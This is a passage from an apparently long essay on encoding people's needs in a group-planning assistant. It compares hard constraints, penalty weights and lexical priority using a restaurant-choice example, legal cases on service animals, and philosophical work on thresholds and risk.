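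If a wider search finds nothing, the assistant should relax preferences before needs, and try loosening a preference before dropping it. Guest 4 might not want to abandon a budget but might accept $35 instead of $30. Telling the group that nowhere suits Ana and Ben would be tactless, and also unfair because the price limit is as much a part of the conflict as the stairs. The assistant could instead say, "Nowhere on Saturday is step-free, peanut-free and under $30." This is accurate and blames nobody, though it could still reveal a medical need that somebody wanted to keep private.

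### Choosing which need goes unmet

Now suppose the Bistro closes and the assistant can find no replacement, leaving only the Loft and the Noodle bar. "Step-free" and "safe for Ben" then form a conflict set by themselves. If both needs are in the background, the assistant can't suggest anything, because no change to anybody's preferences will help. It has to move the needs into the foreground and tell the group. There are several ways to choose between the two needs.

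**Break the fewest needs.** Each restaurant breaks one need, so this rule produces a tie. If the assistant then goes by ratings, it chooses the Loft. The rule is also poor when there is no tie, because the assistant would choose a restaurant that endangers Ben over one that gives a friend with a sore knee a long walk and another friend nowhere to pray.

**Cause the least serious harm.** The result of this rule depends on whether the assistant assumes that people will go along with a plan that fails them or stay away. If Ben would eat at the Noodle bar, the rule seems to favour the Loft, because a dangerous allergic reaction is more serious than being left out of a dinner. If he would stay at home instead, his loss would be much the same as Ana's.

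To apply this rule to many needs at once, a developer has to choose how to weigh them against each other. *Inverse QUICKXPLAIN vs. MAXSAT*, by Walter, Felfernig and Küchlin, compares two methods. One goes through the constraints in strict order of importance, while the other keeps the set with the greatest total weight. If Ben's safety has a weight of 5 and conflicts with three lesser needs weighted 2 each, the first method protects Ben and the second protects the other three, by 6 points to 5. The second method brings back the adding up of weights that hard constraints were meant to avoid.

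**Taking turns** shares out exclusion more fairly but doesn't reduce it. If the friends have ten dinners and always go to the Loft, Ana misses all ten, whereas if they alternate, she and Ben miss five each. Turn-taking works better when the harm is small and people recover from it, as when two colleagues in distant time zones alternate between early and late meetings. It can't justify making Ben eat something dangerous because it's his turn.

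**The group could split up for dinner.** Two of the friends would eat with Ana at the Noodle bar and the other two with Ben at the Loft, and all six would meet in the park afterwards. Nobody would eat alone or miss the evening, although Ana and Ben would see little of each other.

Of these, I expect most groups to prefer the linked dinners for one evening and to look harder for another restaurant if the problem keeps happening.

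 Ana and Ben may see it differently, so the assistant should ask them before it proposes anything to the others.

### Needs that clash with other needs

Ana's and Ben's needs conflict only because no open restaurant meets both. Other needs seem to conflict wherever the group goes. Malloy's *On Friction* gives the example of two classmates: Sarah, who needs her service dog with her at all times, and Jamal, who is severely allergic to dogs. Independence Australia's *How to deal with competing access needs* describes a room where one person needs low light to avoid a migraine and another needs bright light to see an interpreter. Somebody who lip-reads also needs good light.

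Suppose the lip-reader needs at least 300 lux (a unit of brightness) and the person with migraines can bear at most 100. If the assistant has one variable for the brightness of the room, no value meets both needs. But it could use separate variables for the light on the speaker's face and the light at each seat. A lamp beside the speaker and a dim seat at the back might then work for both people. This works better in a lecture than at dinner, where the lip-reader has to see five faces, including that of the person with migraines.

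The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Analysis for addressing competing human rights situations* takes a similar approach to a teacher with a service dog and a student who is allergic to it. Ontario's human rights code ranks neither need above the other. The commission advises the school to first find out whether the needs really conflict, by asking what the dog does in the classroom, whether the teacher could get that help in another way, and whether the student could join another class. If no arrangement fully meets both needs, the school must look for the one that compromises them least. The person whose claim gives way may still be owed some accommodation.

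That search sometimes fails, as it did in *Cohen v. Clark* (2020), an Iowa Supreme Court decision reproduced on animallaw.info about two tenants on the same hallway. Karen Cohen, who had a severe allergy to pets, chose the building because it banned them. David Clark signed his lease two months later, then asked to keep a dog for his mental health. The landlord gave the tenants separate staircases and bought Cohen an air purifier, but rejected airlock doors, which would have cost almost $82,000. Cohen still had allergic reactions and spent less time at home.

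The court decided by four votes to three that the landlord shouldn't have allowed the dog, because Cohen had signed first and the dog was a direct threat to her health. The landlord also had flats in other buildings that allowed pets. The judges stressed that they were balancing the facts of one case, and that the result might differ for a service animal that helps a blind person.

An assistant shouldn't turn this decision into a rule that the first request wins. Cohen had relied on a promise when she chose her home, whereas the first person to mention a need in a group chat may only have been the first to see the message. The threat to health is a better basis for a rule, and it has influenced other cases. Mondaq's *Can businesses exclude service animals based on the allergies of others* describes a medical practice where a doctor was allergic to dogs. The practice let a patient choose between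 leaving her service dog with her companion during the appointment and seeing another doctor with the dog. The court accepted that an allergy isn't normally enough to exclude a service dog, but held that a direct threat can be.

Disability scholars often call these situations *access friction*, and many resist treating it as a fault to remove. Silverman, in *Navigating "Access Friction" in Teaching*, argues that needs can appear to conflict without being "in competition", as long as everyone is willing to work towards a solution. The speaker in BCcampus' *Accessibility Bites Access Friction Transcript* (2025) accepts that no design can meet every need, and thinks friction can encourage people to collaborate. Hamraie and Fritsch go further: they reject the idea that access means fitting disabled people into ordinary arrangements, and they value the conflict that arises when disabled people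 challenge those arrangements.

Tang and Piper saw this in practice during six months with the water-sports non-profit, where they interviewed 17 people. The non-profit began as a small team of blind and partially sighted paddlers who mostly kept in touch by text message, but as it grew, the texts became unmanageable. A coach of the youth team liked TeamSnap, an app for sports clubs, but a blind athlete found it hard to read. The adult team compromised on WhatsApp, although another blind athlete found it hard to set up and sometimes had to text a teammate to find out what a new message said.

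Tang and Piper argue that the members' needs could have been reconciled, and that the conflict arose largely because companies design organised messaging software for sighted people. They also warn that when a group agrees on a shared norm, its least powerful members often have to adapt. The non-profit's director, who has low vision, was less worried about this. He expected blind members to learn to find information in WhatsApp, and said most of the objections faded once they had.

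In constraint satisfaction terms, these scholars object to what planners treat as fixed. The blind athletes' needs conflict with the coaches' need for order if a developer assumes the software can't change, but changing the software is also an option. This is useful advice for an assistant, though Silverman's approach depends on everyone's willingness to cooperate. It also takes time, and six people who are hungry on a Saturday night can't wait for a company to redesign its app.

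### When separate provision is a solution

When two people's needs can't be met in the same space, the obvious solution is to separate them. American rules on service dogs allow this within limits. According to the National Park Service, if an allergic person and a service dog's handler must use the same room or building, both should be accommodated, if possible in different parts of the room or in different rooms. But staff can't isolate the handler from other visitors.

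The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions about Service Animals and the ADA* makes a similar distinction. A boarding school may keep dogs out of the part of a dormitory reserved for students with dog allergies, which protects those students from harm. But a hotel can't confine guests with service dogs to designated rooms for the sake of other guests' comfort.

Separating people can also exclude them. The official commentary on the 1991 regulations, reproduced by Corada, gives the example of a restaurant that makes people with mental disabilities eat in its back room. Under the Department of Justice's *Title II Technical Assistance Manual*, public bodies may run separate programmes where these are necessary for equal opportunity and suit the particular person, but may not use them as a reason to exclude people from the regular ones. A disabled person may also turn down an accommodation,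 under the regulation in FindLaw's *Integrated settings*.

These rules don't govern a dinner among friends, but they suggest that before an assistant splits a group, it should ask whether the split is necessary and whether each part of the group still gets what it came for. If the Bistro is open, the split isn't necessary, however much the others prefer the Loft. A dim area at the back of a lecture hall lets the person with migraines hear the same lecture as everyone else. A table for Ana on the ground floor of the Loft, with a video call to her friends upstairs, gives her a meal but not their company, which she came for.

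The assistant should also consider who does the extra work. The non-profit's separate channels let each team use an app that suited it better, but somebody had to pass information between them. At one meeting, Tang and Piper watched the director and three coaches spend considerable time copying the website's calendar onto their own devices. The blind athletes had no access to the leaders' shared workspace, so they depended on others to tell them what was discussed there. An assistant could make separate channels less of a burden by doing much of the copying, but it wouldn't give the athletes a say in the leaders' discussions.

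Some of these conditions can be hard constraints. An assistant can require that nobody ends up alone and that the same person doesn't have to move every time. But it can't tell from a seating plan whether Ana would rather eat at the Noodle bar with two friends or wait a week and eat with all five. It has to ask her, preferably in private, before the others start to like the idea.

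## Encoding a need as a heavy weight

When only the Loft and the Noodle bar were open, the two hard constraints left the assistant with nothing to suggest. An assistant that turns needs into numerical weights can always suggest something, because some plan always has the highest score. But if a need's weight is too small, less important things can outweigh it, as 150 tooth caps outweighed an appendectomy in Oregon.

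### Multipliers and penalties

A *multiplier* counts the ratings of a person with a need *w* times and everyone else's once. A *penalty* counts everyone's ratings once, then subtracts P points for each need that a place leaves unmet:

score(x) = r₁(x) + … + rₙ(x) − P × (number of needs unmet at x)

The four original restaurants then score as follows.

| Method | Loft | Noodle bar | Bistro | Canteen |
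|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for Ana only | 44 | 33 + 8w | 31 + 7w | 25 + 5w |
| Multiplier for Ana and Ben | 36 + 8w | 33 + 8w | 24 + 14w | 20 + 10w |
| Penalty for each unmet need | 44 − P | 41 − P | 38 | 30 |

Suppose the developer multiplies only Ana's ratings by w. Once w is above 1.375, the assistant switches from the Loft to the Noodle bar, where Ben can't safely eat. A larger weight doesn't help, because Ana rates the Noodle bar one point above the Bistro, and the weight multiplies that point too. If the developer also multiplies Ben's ratings by w, the Bistro wins once w is above 2. With a penalty instead, it wins once P is above 6.

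The multiplier has two weaknesses that the penalty avoids. The first is that it works only if the rating reflects the need. If the assistant estimates Ana's rating of the Loft from the food and price alone and enters an 8, the Loft scores 36 + 16w and beats the Bistro at every weight. The penalty depends on the stairs, not on the rating, so the Bistro would still win if P were above 14.

A multiplier also gives extra weight to Ana's and Ben's tastes. Suppose there is a step-free trattoria with a safe kitchen, which Ana and Ben each rate 6 and the other four each rate 9. Without weighting, it scores 48 points to the Bistro's 38. With w at 10, the Bistro wins by 164 to 156. The other four each lose 3 points so that Ana and Ben can each gain 1, even though nobody's need is at stake.

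### When a penalty works like a hard constraint

A large enough penalty gives the same answer as a hard constraint. Suppose there are n people, and no one's ratings of any two plans differ by more than R.

1. The total ratings of two plans can't differ by more than nR, which happens only if everybody prefers the same plan by the full R.
2. If one plan leaves more needs unmet than another, it loses at least P more points in penalties.
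3. If P is greater than nR, the ratings can never make up for that loss, so the plan with fewer unmet needs always scores higher.
4. If some plan meets every need, the winner must therefore meet every need too. Among such plans there are no penalties, so the highest total wins, exactly as it would after filtering.
5. If no plan meets every need, the assistant picks the plan that leaves the fewest unmet, and uses ratings only to break ties.

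For six friends and a scale from 0 to 10, nR is 60, so a penalty of 61 is always enough. *Quantum Optimization in Loc(Q)ation Science* (2026) proves a similar result for problems with yes-or-no decisions. There, the penalty must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the objective's coefficients, and the result again assumes that a feasible plan exists.

These bounds are safe but higher than necessary, since the dinner needed only 6. *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem* (Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues, 2023) gives a tighter one. To apply it to ratings, a developer takes any upper limit on the total, subtracts the total of any plan known to meet every need, and adds a small margin. No dinner can score more than 60 and the Bistro scores 38, so any penalty above 22 will do. If the developer also knows that no restaurant beats the Loft's 44, the penalty only has to exceed 6.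 But finding the smallest sufficient penalty can be as hard as solving the original problem.

For a choice among 50 restaurants, a penalty of a million works as well as 61. But such a large penalty can cause trouble in large problems with approximate solvers, which search for a good plan without checking them all. According to *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018), an oversized penalty outweighs the original objective so heavily that the solver can hardly distinguish a good solution from a mediocre one. When Alessandroni and colleagues chose small investment portfolios on a quantum computer, using a smaller penalty than the usual large one made the best portfolio more than ten times as likely to come up. With the usual penalty, the results were about as good as picking permitted portfolios at random. Approximate solvers also run on ordinary computers, and a hospital planning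 thousands of shifts may well use one.

### The weight called "top"

Computer scientists have built this idea into standard tools. In a *weighted constraint satisfaction problem*, each constraint assigns a cost to every combination of values, and the solver looks for the lowest total. A special cost, often called *top*, marks forbidden combinations. *Virtual Arc Consistency for Linear Constraints in Cost Function Networks* (2025) defines a constraint as hard if its only costs are 0 and top, and soft otherwise. The ordinary constraint satisfaction used for the dinner is the special case in which every constraint is hard.

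In *Bounds Arc Consistency for Weighted CSPs* (2014), subtracting any smaller cost from top leaves top, even if top is a finite number, so no saving elsewhere can make a forbidden plan acceptable. A plan whose cost reaches top doesn't count as a solution. If only the Loft and the Noodle bar were open, a solver of this kind would report no solution, while an assistant with an ordinary penalty of 61 would book the Loft.

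*MaxSAT* applies the same approach to true-or-false statements. Each condition, or *clause*, has a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of the clauses it breaks. In *partial* MaxSAT some clauses are hard, and for years the standard way to write one was to give it a weight greater than the sum of the soft weights. toulbar2's *Partial Weighted MaxSAT format* gives an example in which the soft clauses weigh 8, 4 and 3, a total of 15, and each hard clause weighs 16.

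In the Saturday dinner from the previous section, the group had four requests, and each restaurant failed at least one. If Guest 4's price limit has a weight of 4 and Guest 6's quiet room has a weight of 3, the soft weights add up to 7, so each need gets a weight of 8 to outweigh them combined.

| Place | Requests it breaks | Weight broken |
|---|---|---|
| Loft | Step-free | 8 |
| Noodle bar | Safe for Ben | 8 |
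| Bistro | $30 or less, quiet | 7 |

The Bistro wins, although it breaks two requests and the others break one each. Now suppose Guest 5 asks for an outdoor table, with a weight of 2, and only the Loft has one. The Bistro's total rises to 9. Unless someone remembers to raise the weight of a need from 8 to 10, the assistant books the Loft because it has an outdoor table.

Specialists make this kind of mistake too. The organisers of the MaxSAT Evaluation (2021), an annual contest for solvers, announced that they would abolish top because people often computed it wrongly. Its usual value, one more than the sum of the soft weights, could also grow too large for the computer to store. Since 2022, files have marked each hard clause with "h" instead. Under the rules of the MaxSAT Evaluation (2022), a solver is buggy if it returns an answer that breaks a hard clause, and it must report "unsatisfiable"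 if the hard clauses can't all hold. A group assistant's developers could likewise store "need" as a label, even if the program later converts it to a number.

Weights can also rank needs by importance. Suppose the six friends have up to five needs related to taking part, and Ben's allergy should come before all of them. Each of the five gets a penalty of 61, as before. A plan that is safe for Ben might break all five, for a total penalty of 305, and score up to 60 points lower on ratings, so the penalty for his allergy has to be at least 366. A third level would require a penalty in the thousands if the second level also held several needs.

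In *linear* problems, goals and limits are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. For these problems, Sherali and Soyster proved in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that some set of weights always reproduces a strict order of goals. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives a recipe for the weights. With k goals, the most important gets a weight of Nᵏ⁻¹, the next Nᵏ⁻², and so on down to 1, where N is a sufficiently large number. In earlier recipes, the weights depended on the problem's limits, such as a budget of $30. The new recipe works for any limits, so a developer wouldn't have to recalculate N if the budget rose to $35. Outside linear problems, some orderings can't be represented by any set of weights.

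### A weight that fails in larger groups

A penalty of 61 is large enough for six people but may be too small for sixty. Suppose Ana and Ben go out with *m* others, each of whom rates the Loft 9 and the Bistro 6. With a multiplier *w* on Ana's and Ben's ratings, the Loft scores 9m + 8w and the Bistro 6m + 14w, so the Bistro wins only if w > m/2. With a penalty *P* on the Loft instead, the Loft scores 9m + 8 − P and the Bistro 6m + 14, so the Bistro wins only if P > 3m − 6.

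| Others at dinner | Multiplier must exceed | Penalty must exceed | Penalty that is always enough (above nR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| 10 | 5 | 24 | 120 |
| 20 | 10 | 54 | 220 |
| 50 | 25 | 144 | 520 |

A developer who tests the assistant on groups of six might settle on a multiplier of 3 or a penalty of 10, and either would send every test group to the Bistro. But the penalty is too small when there are six others instead of four, and the multiplier is too small when there are seven. The assistant then books the Loft without an error message, so the developer will probably learn of the problem from Ana.

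The penalty of 10 can also fail among the original six. If the Bistro is fully booked, the best suitable place is the Canteen, with 30 points, but the Loft still wins with 34 after the penalty. So the penalty fails when Ana has the fewest alternatives.

An easy way to stop group size from mattering in the penalty form is to subtract P from the group's average rating instead of its total. Two averages can't differ by more than R, so any penalty above 10 is enough for a group of any size. This answers much of the objection, as long as everyone keeps to the scale. Averaging doesn't help with a fixed multiplier, because it divides every restaurant's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

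### What weights do better

The best argument for weights is that many needs come in degrees. Suppose the friend with chronic fatigue says she can walk about 300 metres from the station. A hard constraint rejects a restaurant at 320 metres as firmly as one at 2 kilometres. With a penalty of 5 points for every 100 metres over her limit, the first restaurant loses 1 point and the second loses 85. The penalty matches what she meant by "about" much better, as long as she agrees an extra 20 metres won't hurt her.

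Such a penalty keeps the group within her 300-metre limit only if it outweighs what the group gains by walking further. Suppose restaurants improve with distance from the station, so that each extra 100 metres adds 2 points to the group's total. If the penalty is 1 point per 100 metres beyond her limit, the group still gains by walking further. If it is anything above 2, the group does best to stop at exactly 300 metres.

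This is a simple case of a well-known result about *exact penalties* for convex problems. Roughly, a problem is convex if a compromise between two permitted plans is also permitted and scores no worse than their average. *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (Mangasarian, 1983) builds on earlier work by Willard Zangwill and on *Exact penalty functions in nonlinear programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979). If the problem has a solution and meets some technical conditions, a finite penalty on each unit of violation gives the same solution as the constraint. The penalty only has to be greater than the largest *Lagrange multiplier*, which is the rate at which relaxing a constraint slightly would improve the best result. In the walking example, that rate is 2 points per 100 metres.

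The penalty has to apply only to the distance beyond the limit. If the assistant penalises every metre, a penalty below 2 per metre sends the group as far as it can go, and a penalty above 2 keeps it at the station. At exactly 2, all distances score the same, including 300 metres.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise this second method, which is a common way to train AI models. In one test, they trained a small model to give one of two answers an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that kept adjusting the weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings, and the model was right 84% of the time, against 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They admit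 that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked. But a developer who trains an assistant to respect needs by adding a term with a fixed weight to its training score should expect a good deal of trial and error.

The other practical advantage of weights is that they still produce a choice when needs conflict. Suppose the developer sets the penalty at 90 for Ben's safety and 70 for Ana's access. Both are above 60, so the assistant meets both needs whenever it can. If only the Loft and the Noodle bar are open, the Loft scores −26 and the Noodle bar −49, so the assistant books the Loft. For a hospital that must staff a ward tonight, the least bad rota is far more useful than a message that no rota exists.

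The friends have time to talk, though, so an automatic answer may be worse for them than none. The assistant has decided that Ana stays at home, based on two numbers she never saw, and the others can't tell this from the score. If the assistant also lists every need its plan leaves unmet and asks before booking, the friends still get an answer and avoid most of the harm.

### What a constraint costs

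Economists call the rate in the walking example a *shadow price*, meaning how much the best result would improve if someone relaxed a constraint by one unit. The need for a step-free entrance can't be relaxed by one unit, but the assistant can compare the best total with and without it, and do the same for Ben's need for a safe kitchen. With both needs in force, the best total is the Bistro's 38. Without the step-free entrance it is the Loft's 44, and without Ben's safe kitchen it is the Noodle bar's 41, so the two constraints lower the best total by 6 points and 3 points respectively.

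A hard constraint makes the group give something up, even if nobody works out how much, unless the group's favourite plan already meets the constraint. Defenders of weights say it is better to know the amount, since a filter that books a restaurant two hours away has also traded the group's time to meet a need. A public body with a fixed budget has a stronger reason to work it out, because money spent on one person's need may not be available for another's.

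One reply is that putting a number on a need invites people to trade it away. The four guests might never think of leaving Ana out, but if the assistant announces that meeting her need for a step-free entrance lowers their score by 6 points, one of them may start to wonder whether that is too much. Ana would also read the message. The developer faces a similar temptation. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a weight relaxes a requirement just as loosening a limit does, yet can pass for routine tuning. Their example is a language model that is supposed to give no unsafe answers but ends up giving a few because they make it slightly more helpful. Anybody can check whether the assistant kept to "No step at the door", whereas a penalty of 40 doesn't commit it to anything a guest could check. Most people also have little idea what number to choose.

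This reply is persuasive about what to show the group, but it isn't a reason not to find out how much meeting each need worsens the best available option. A developer can measure this without weights. The assistant can keep both needs as hard constraints, solve the problem with and without each one, and report the difference to whoever can improve the options, such as a conference organiser choosing next year's venue.

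The number of points the group gives up for an entrance Ana can use depends mostly on which restaurants are available. The loss is 6 points when the Bistro has a table, 14 when it is full and the group has to eat at the Canteen, and 2 once the Grill opens, though her wheelchair is the same on all three nights. A large loss is therefore a reason to look for another restaurant before anyone asks her to stay at home.

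## Giving needs lexical priority

An assistant can also give needs lexical priority, using preferences only to break ties. To state this exactly, let N(x) measure how well plan x meets the group's needs, and V(x) how much the group likes it. In *lexicographic* order, usually shortened to lexical order, x ranks above y if

- N(x) > N(y), or
- N(x) = N(y) and V(x) > V(y).

If N simply counts unmet needs, with fewer being better, the four restaurants rank as follows.

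| Place | Unmet needs | Total rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro | 0 | 38 | 1 |
| Canteen | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Loft | 1 | 44 | 3 |
| Noodle bar | 1 | 41 | 4 |

Two hard constraints would remove the bottom two rows, whereas a lexical order keeps them as fallbacks. A large enough penalty gives the same ranking as the lexical order.

The order of the bottom two rows is debatable, because Ana stays at home if the others like the Loft's food three points better. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a similar case in which a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives, and that the two people in danger should have equal chances. By the same reasoning, the assistant should toss a coin between the Loft and the Noodle bar, or ask Ana and Ben, before it considers anybody's taste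 in food.

### Rawls's order of priority

Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, credits the term to John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls put equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the principle that economic inequalities should benefit the worst off third. A government that follows this order can't restrict free speech to raise incomes, even if the poorest would gain most.

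Rawls warned that a strict order of principles works only if the earlier ones are limited in scope and make definite demands that a society can meet, because otherwise the later ones never affect the decision. "A step-free entrance" is a definite demand, and once several restaurants have one, the group's tastes can decide between them. "As little risk to Ben as possible" doesn't set a level of risk that is low enough, so the group's tastes might never count. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls allowed that a principle of meeting basic needs might come even before the liberties, at least where people must have those needs met to understand and use their liberties.

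### Leximin

*Leximin* applies lexical order to people instead of principles. It compares two plans by their worst-off members, then by their second worst-off if those tie, and so on. The economist Amartya Sen proposed it in 1970 to fix least misery, which considers only the worst-off member.

Leximin doesn't help Ana if the assistant applies it to ratings. When the Bistro and the Canteen are full and Guest 6 gives the Grill a 0, the three remaining places tie under least misery. Their second-lowest ratings also tie, at 8. The third-lowest is 9 at the Loft and 8 at the other two, so the assistant books the Loft, although everybody could eat at the Grill.

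It makes more sense as a measure of how well a plan meets needs. For example, suppose a family is planning a day out and three members have different needs. The table shows the share of the day in which each of the three could take part.

| Outing | Grandmother | Uncle | Child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 20% | 90% | 90% | 200 |
| Zoo | 100% | 20% | 60% | 180 |
| Beach | 100% | 100% | 15% | 215 |

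Leximin eliminates the beach first, because its lowest figure is 15%, while the castle and the zoo tie at 20%. The castle then beats the zoo on the second-lowest figure, 90% to 60%. Least misery couldn't have broken that tie. But leximin would reject the beach over that five-point difference even if ten more relatives with needs could take part fully at the beach and only half the time at the castle.

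### Meeting needs, then sharing the rest

Money and food can go to several people in different amounts, which makes a gentler rule possible. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, analyses a rule that first covers each person's need and then divides the remainder equally:

share of person i = need of person i + (total − sum of all needs) / n

Three housemates, for example, have $300 a week for food. One has a medical diet that costs at least $120, and the other two need at least $60 each. Meeting those needs first leaves $60, or $20 each, so the shares are $140, $80 and $80. Equal shares of $100 would leave the first housemate $20 short.

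Tesfatsion argues for dividing the remainder equally because the planner doesn't know people's tastes, and so has no reason to think one person would get more out of an extra dollar than another. If each further dollar also adds less welfare than the one before, equal shares give the highest expected welfare, as long as everyone's needs are met first. Under some further conditions, they also give the best worst-case result.

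A planner who only maximises welfare might not meet people's needs at all. In Tesfatsion's example, two people with the same tastes share one unit of a resource. The first has no minimum need, and the second dies without a certain amount. If that amount is more than 0.24 of the unit, total welfare is highest when the first person gets everything, because the share that merely keeps the second person alive adds nothing to the total. Tesfatsion concludes that the right to subsistence must be a lexically prior principle. The exception is when everybody counts death as infinitely bad, since maximising welfare then protects the second person too.

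The formula fails when there isn't enough to meet everyone's needs. With only $210, the housemates would be $30 short in total, and the rule would leave each of them $10 below what they need, although $210 would fully cover any two. In Tesfatsion's starker version, everyone dies although some could have lived. A lexical order still ranks the possible divisions, but the ranking depends on N. Counting the needs met favours covering two people fully, while applying leximin to the shortfalls spreads the shortage among all three.

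### Why no single score can represent the order

In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a lexical order over continuous quantities can't be represented by a utility function, a single score that is higher for every better-ranked option. For the proof, let s be a plan's safety, any real number from 0 to 1, and let r be its rating, from 0 to 10. Plans are ranked by safety first, and ratings only break ties.

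1. Imagine that some score u(s, r) did represent the order.
2. At each level of safety, a plan rated 10 beats a plan rated 0. There is therefore a gap between u(s, 0) and u(s, 10), and at least one fraction lies inside it.
3. A safer plan rated 0 beats a less safe plan rated 10, so the gaps for different levels of safety never overlap. Each contains a fraction of its own.
4. There would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But mathematicians can list all the fractions one after another, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers. There aren't enough fractions, so no such score exists.

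This result doesn't apply to an assistant choosing among 50 restaurants, because it can number them from 50 for the best down to 1 for the worst. A fixed formula also works if the assistant records risk in steps. With steps of 0.0001, a penalty of just over 600,000 points per unit of risk makes any difference in risk outweigh the friends' ratings, whose totals can differ by at most 60. Halving the step size doubles the required penalty, and if there is no smallest step, no penalty is large enough.

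Programmers can therefore still implement a lexical order despite Debreu's result. But the result does show how extreme the order is, because even the smallest difference in safety outweighs the largest difference in everything else.

### When a trivial gain comes first

The friend with chronic fatigue can walk about 300 metres. If the assistant measures her need by distance from the station, a restaurant 150 metres away ranks above one 160 metres away, even if everybody rates the nearer one 2 and the farther one 9. She loses as much as anybody, because she has to eat there too. Critics of lexical priority regard cases like this as decisive, and it is hard to defend a ranking that leaves the person it protects worse off to save her ten metres she wouldn't notice.

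One reply is to stop counting further gains to her once she has enough. Both restaurants are within 300 metres, so both meet her need, and the assistant can choose between them by rating. Philosophers call this view *sufficientarian*. Harry Frankfurt defended a version of it in 1987, arguing that it matters that everyone has enough, and that inequality above that level is not important in itself. This reply also fits Rawls's condition, because a restaurant can satisfy the requirement "within 300 metres".

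A threshold causes problems when some people fall short of it. Suppose the threshold is a 300-metre walk. If the assistant counts how many people have enough, shortening one friend's walk from 310 metres to 300 is a success, while shortening another's from 2 kilometres to 400 metres counts for nothing. If it adds up the shortfalls instead, trivial gains take priority again, and a 350-metre walk beats a 351-metre one whatever the restaurants are like. Groups that agree on having a threshold can also disagree widely about where to set it, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did. A threshold is still a clear improvement for a need such as a step-free entrance, where falling slightly short usually means not getting in.

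Another reply limits which losses may be added together. Larry Temkin holds that no number of lollipops could make up for an innocent person's death, although adding up may be right when the losses are closer in size. In Alex Voorhoeve's more precise version, a person's claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side, and the planner adds up the claims that count. If being left out gives Ana a claim of strength 100, and competing claims must be at least a tenth as strong to count, the others' small losses of enjoyment don't count, however many guests there are. But six people who would each miss their last train home, each with a claim of strength 20, could together outweigh her claim.

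This is close to how considerate people reason, but it can send an assistant round in circles. Three plans for a conference might each satisfy a different group:

- Plan A satisfies one claim of strength 100.
- Plan B satisfies eleven claims of strength 10.
- Plan C satisfies 121 claims of strength 1.

B beats A by 110 to 100, because the smaller claims are just strong enough to count. C beats B in the same way, by 121 to 110. But claims of strength 1 don't count against a claim of strength 100, so A beats C. Each plan loses to another, so an assistant that compares them two at a time will never settle on one.

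Temkin uses long chains of this kind to question whether "better than" is always transitive, that is, whether A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two plans can depend on what else is available. That may be tolerable when a person is choosing, but it is awkward in software, because adding a restaurant that nobody will choose could change the booking, and users who noticed would probably report the change as a bug.

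### Priority when nothing is certain

Restaurants make mistakes, so Ben runs some risk wherever he eats. A strict order that ranks plans by this risk first would compare two places like this:

| Place | Chance that Ben has a reaction | Total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Terrace | 0.0010 | 50 |
| Diner | 0.0009 | 12 |

Under lexical priority, the assistant chooses the Diner. Over 10,000 dinners, Ben would expect nine reactions instead of ten, but all six friends would have 10,000 poor evenings. No assistant could estimate a kitchen's risk that precisely, so in practice the choice of restaurant would depend on errors in its estimates.

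Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of applying lexical priority to risky choices has bad results. If any chance of violating the higher requirement triggers it, it determines nearly every decision, because nearly everything carries some risk. If only a certain violation triggers it, it never applies, because nothing is certain. The remaining option is a risk threshold, below which lesser goods may count.

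Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the problem with thresholds in 2006. Tarsney describes their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them, which is right if a skier means to kill and absolutely forbidden if he doesn't know what he is doing. If the threshold is a 5% chance of innocence and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one. But you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%.

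A planner could apply the threshold to the whole series of choices, but Huemer replies that this would shut down any large system of criminal justice. Even if a court convicted only when the chance of innocence was below a thousandth of the 5% limit, it could convict about 50 innocent people in a million trials, so the threshold would forbid the series as a whole.

Limiting each person's risk, instead of the risk that somebody is harmed, avoids this result. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, among others, defend a threshold in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). Huemer objects to a limit per person. Applied to a banquet where every guest is allergic to peanuts, his objection is that a caterer with a 10% limit could serve peanuts to one table in ten, chosen by lot. Nobody would face more than a 10% risk, yet a whole table would be certain to fall ill. The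 same limit would forbid a dish that gives one guest a 10.1% risk and everyone else none. The assistant therefore has to consider total expected harm as well as each person's risk.

Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from *stochastic dominance* instead of picking it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of merit and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest cases, this rules out an option once the chance of breaking an absolute rule reaches 50%. Ben would find that far too lax for his dinner, and Tarsney grants that it is far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person. Tarsney offers it as a minimum.

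Huemer himself proposes giving up lexical priority and assigning every requirement a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to happen has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. With W at 100,000 points, cutting Ben's risk from 0.0010 to 0.0009 is worth 10 points. The Terrace's 38-point lead is larger, so the friends go there.

### Keeping priority without infinite weights

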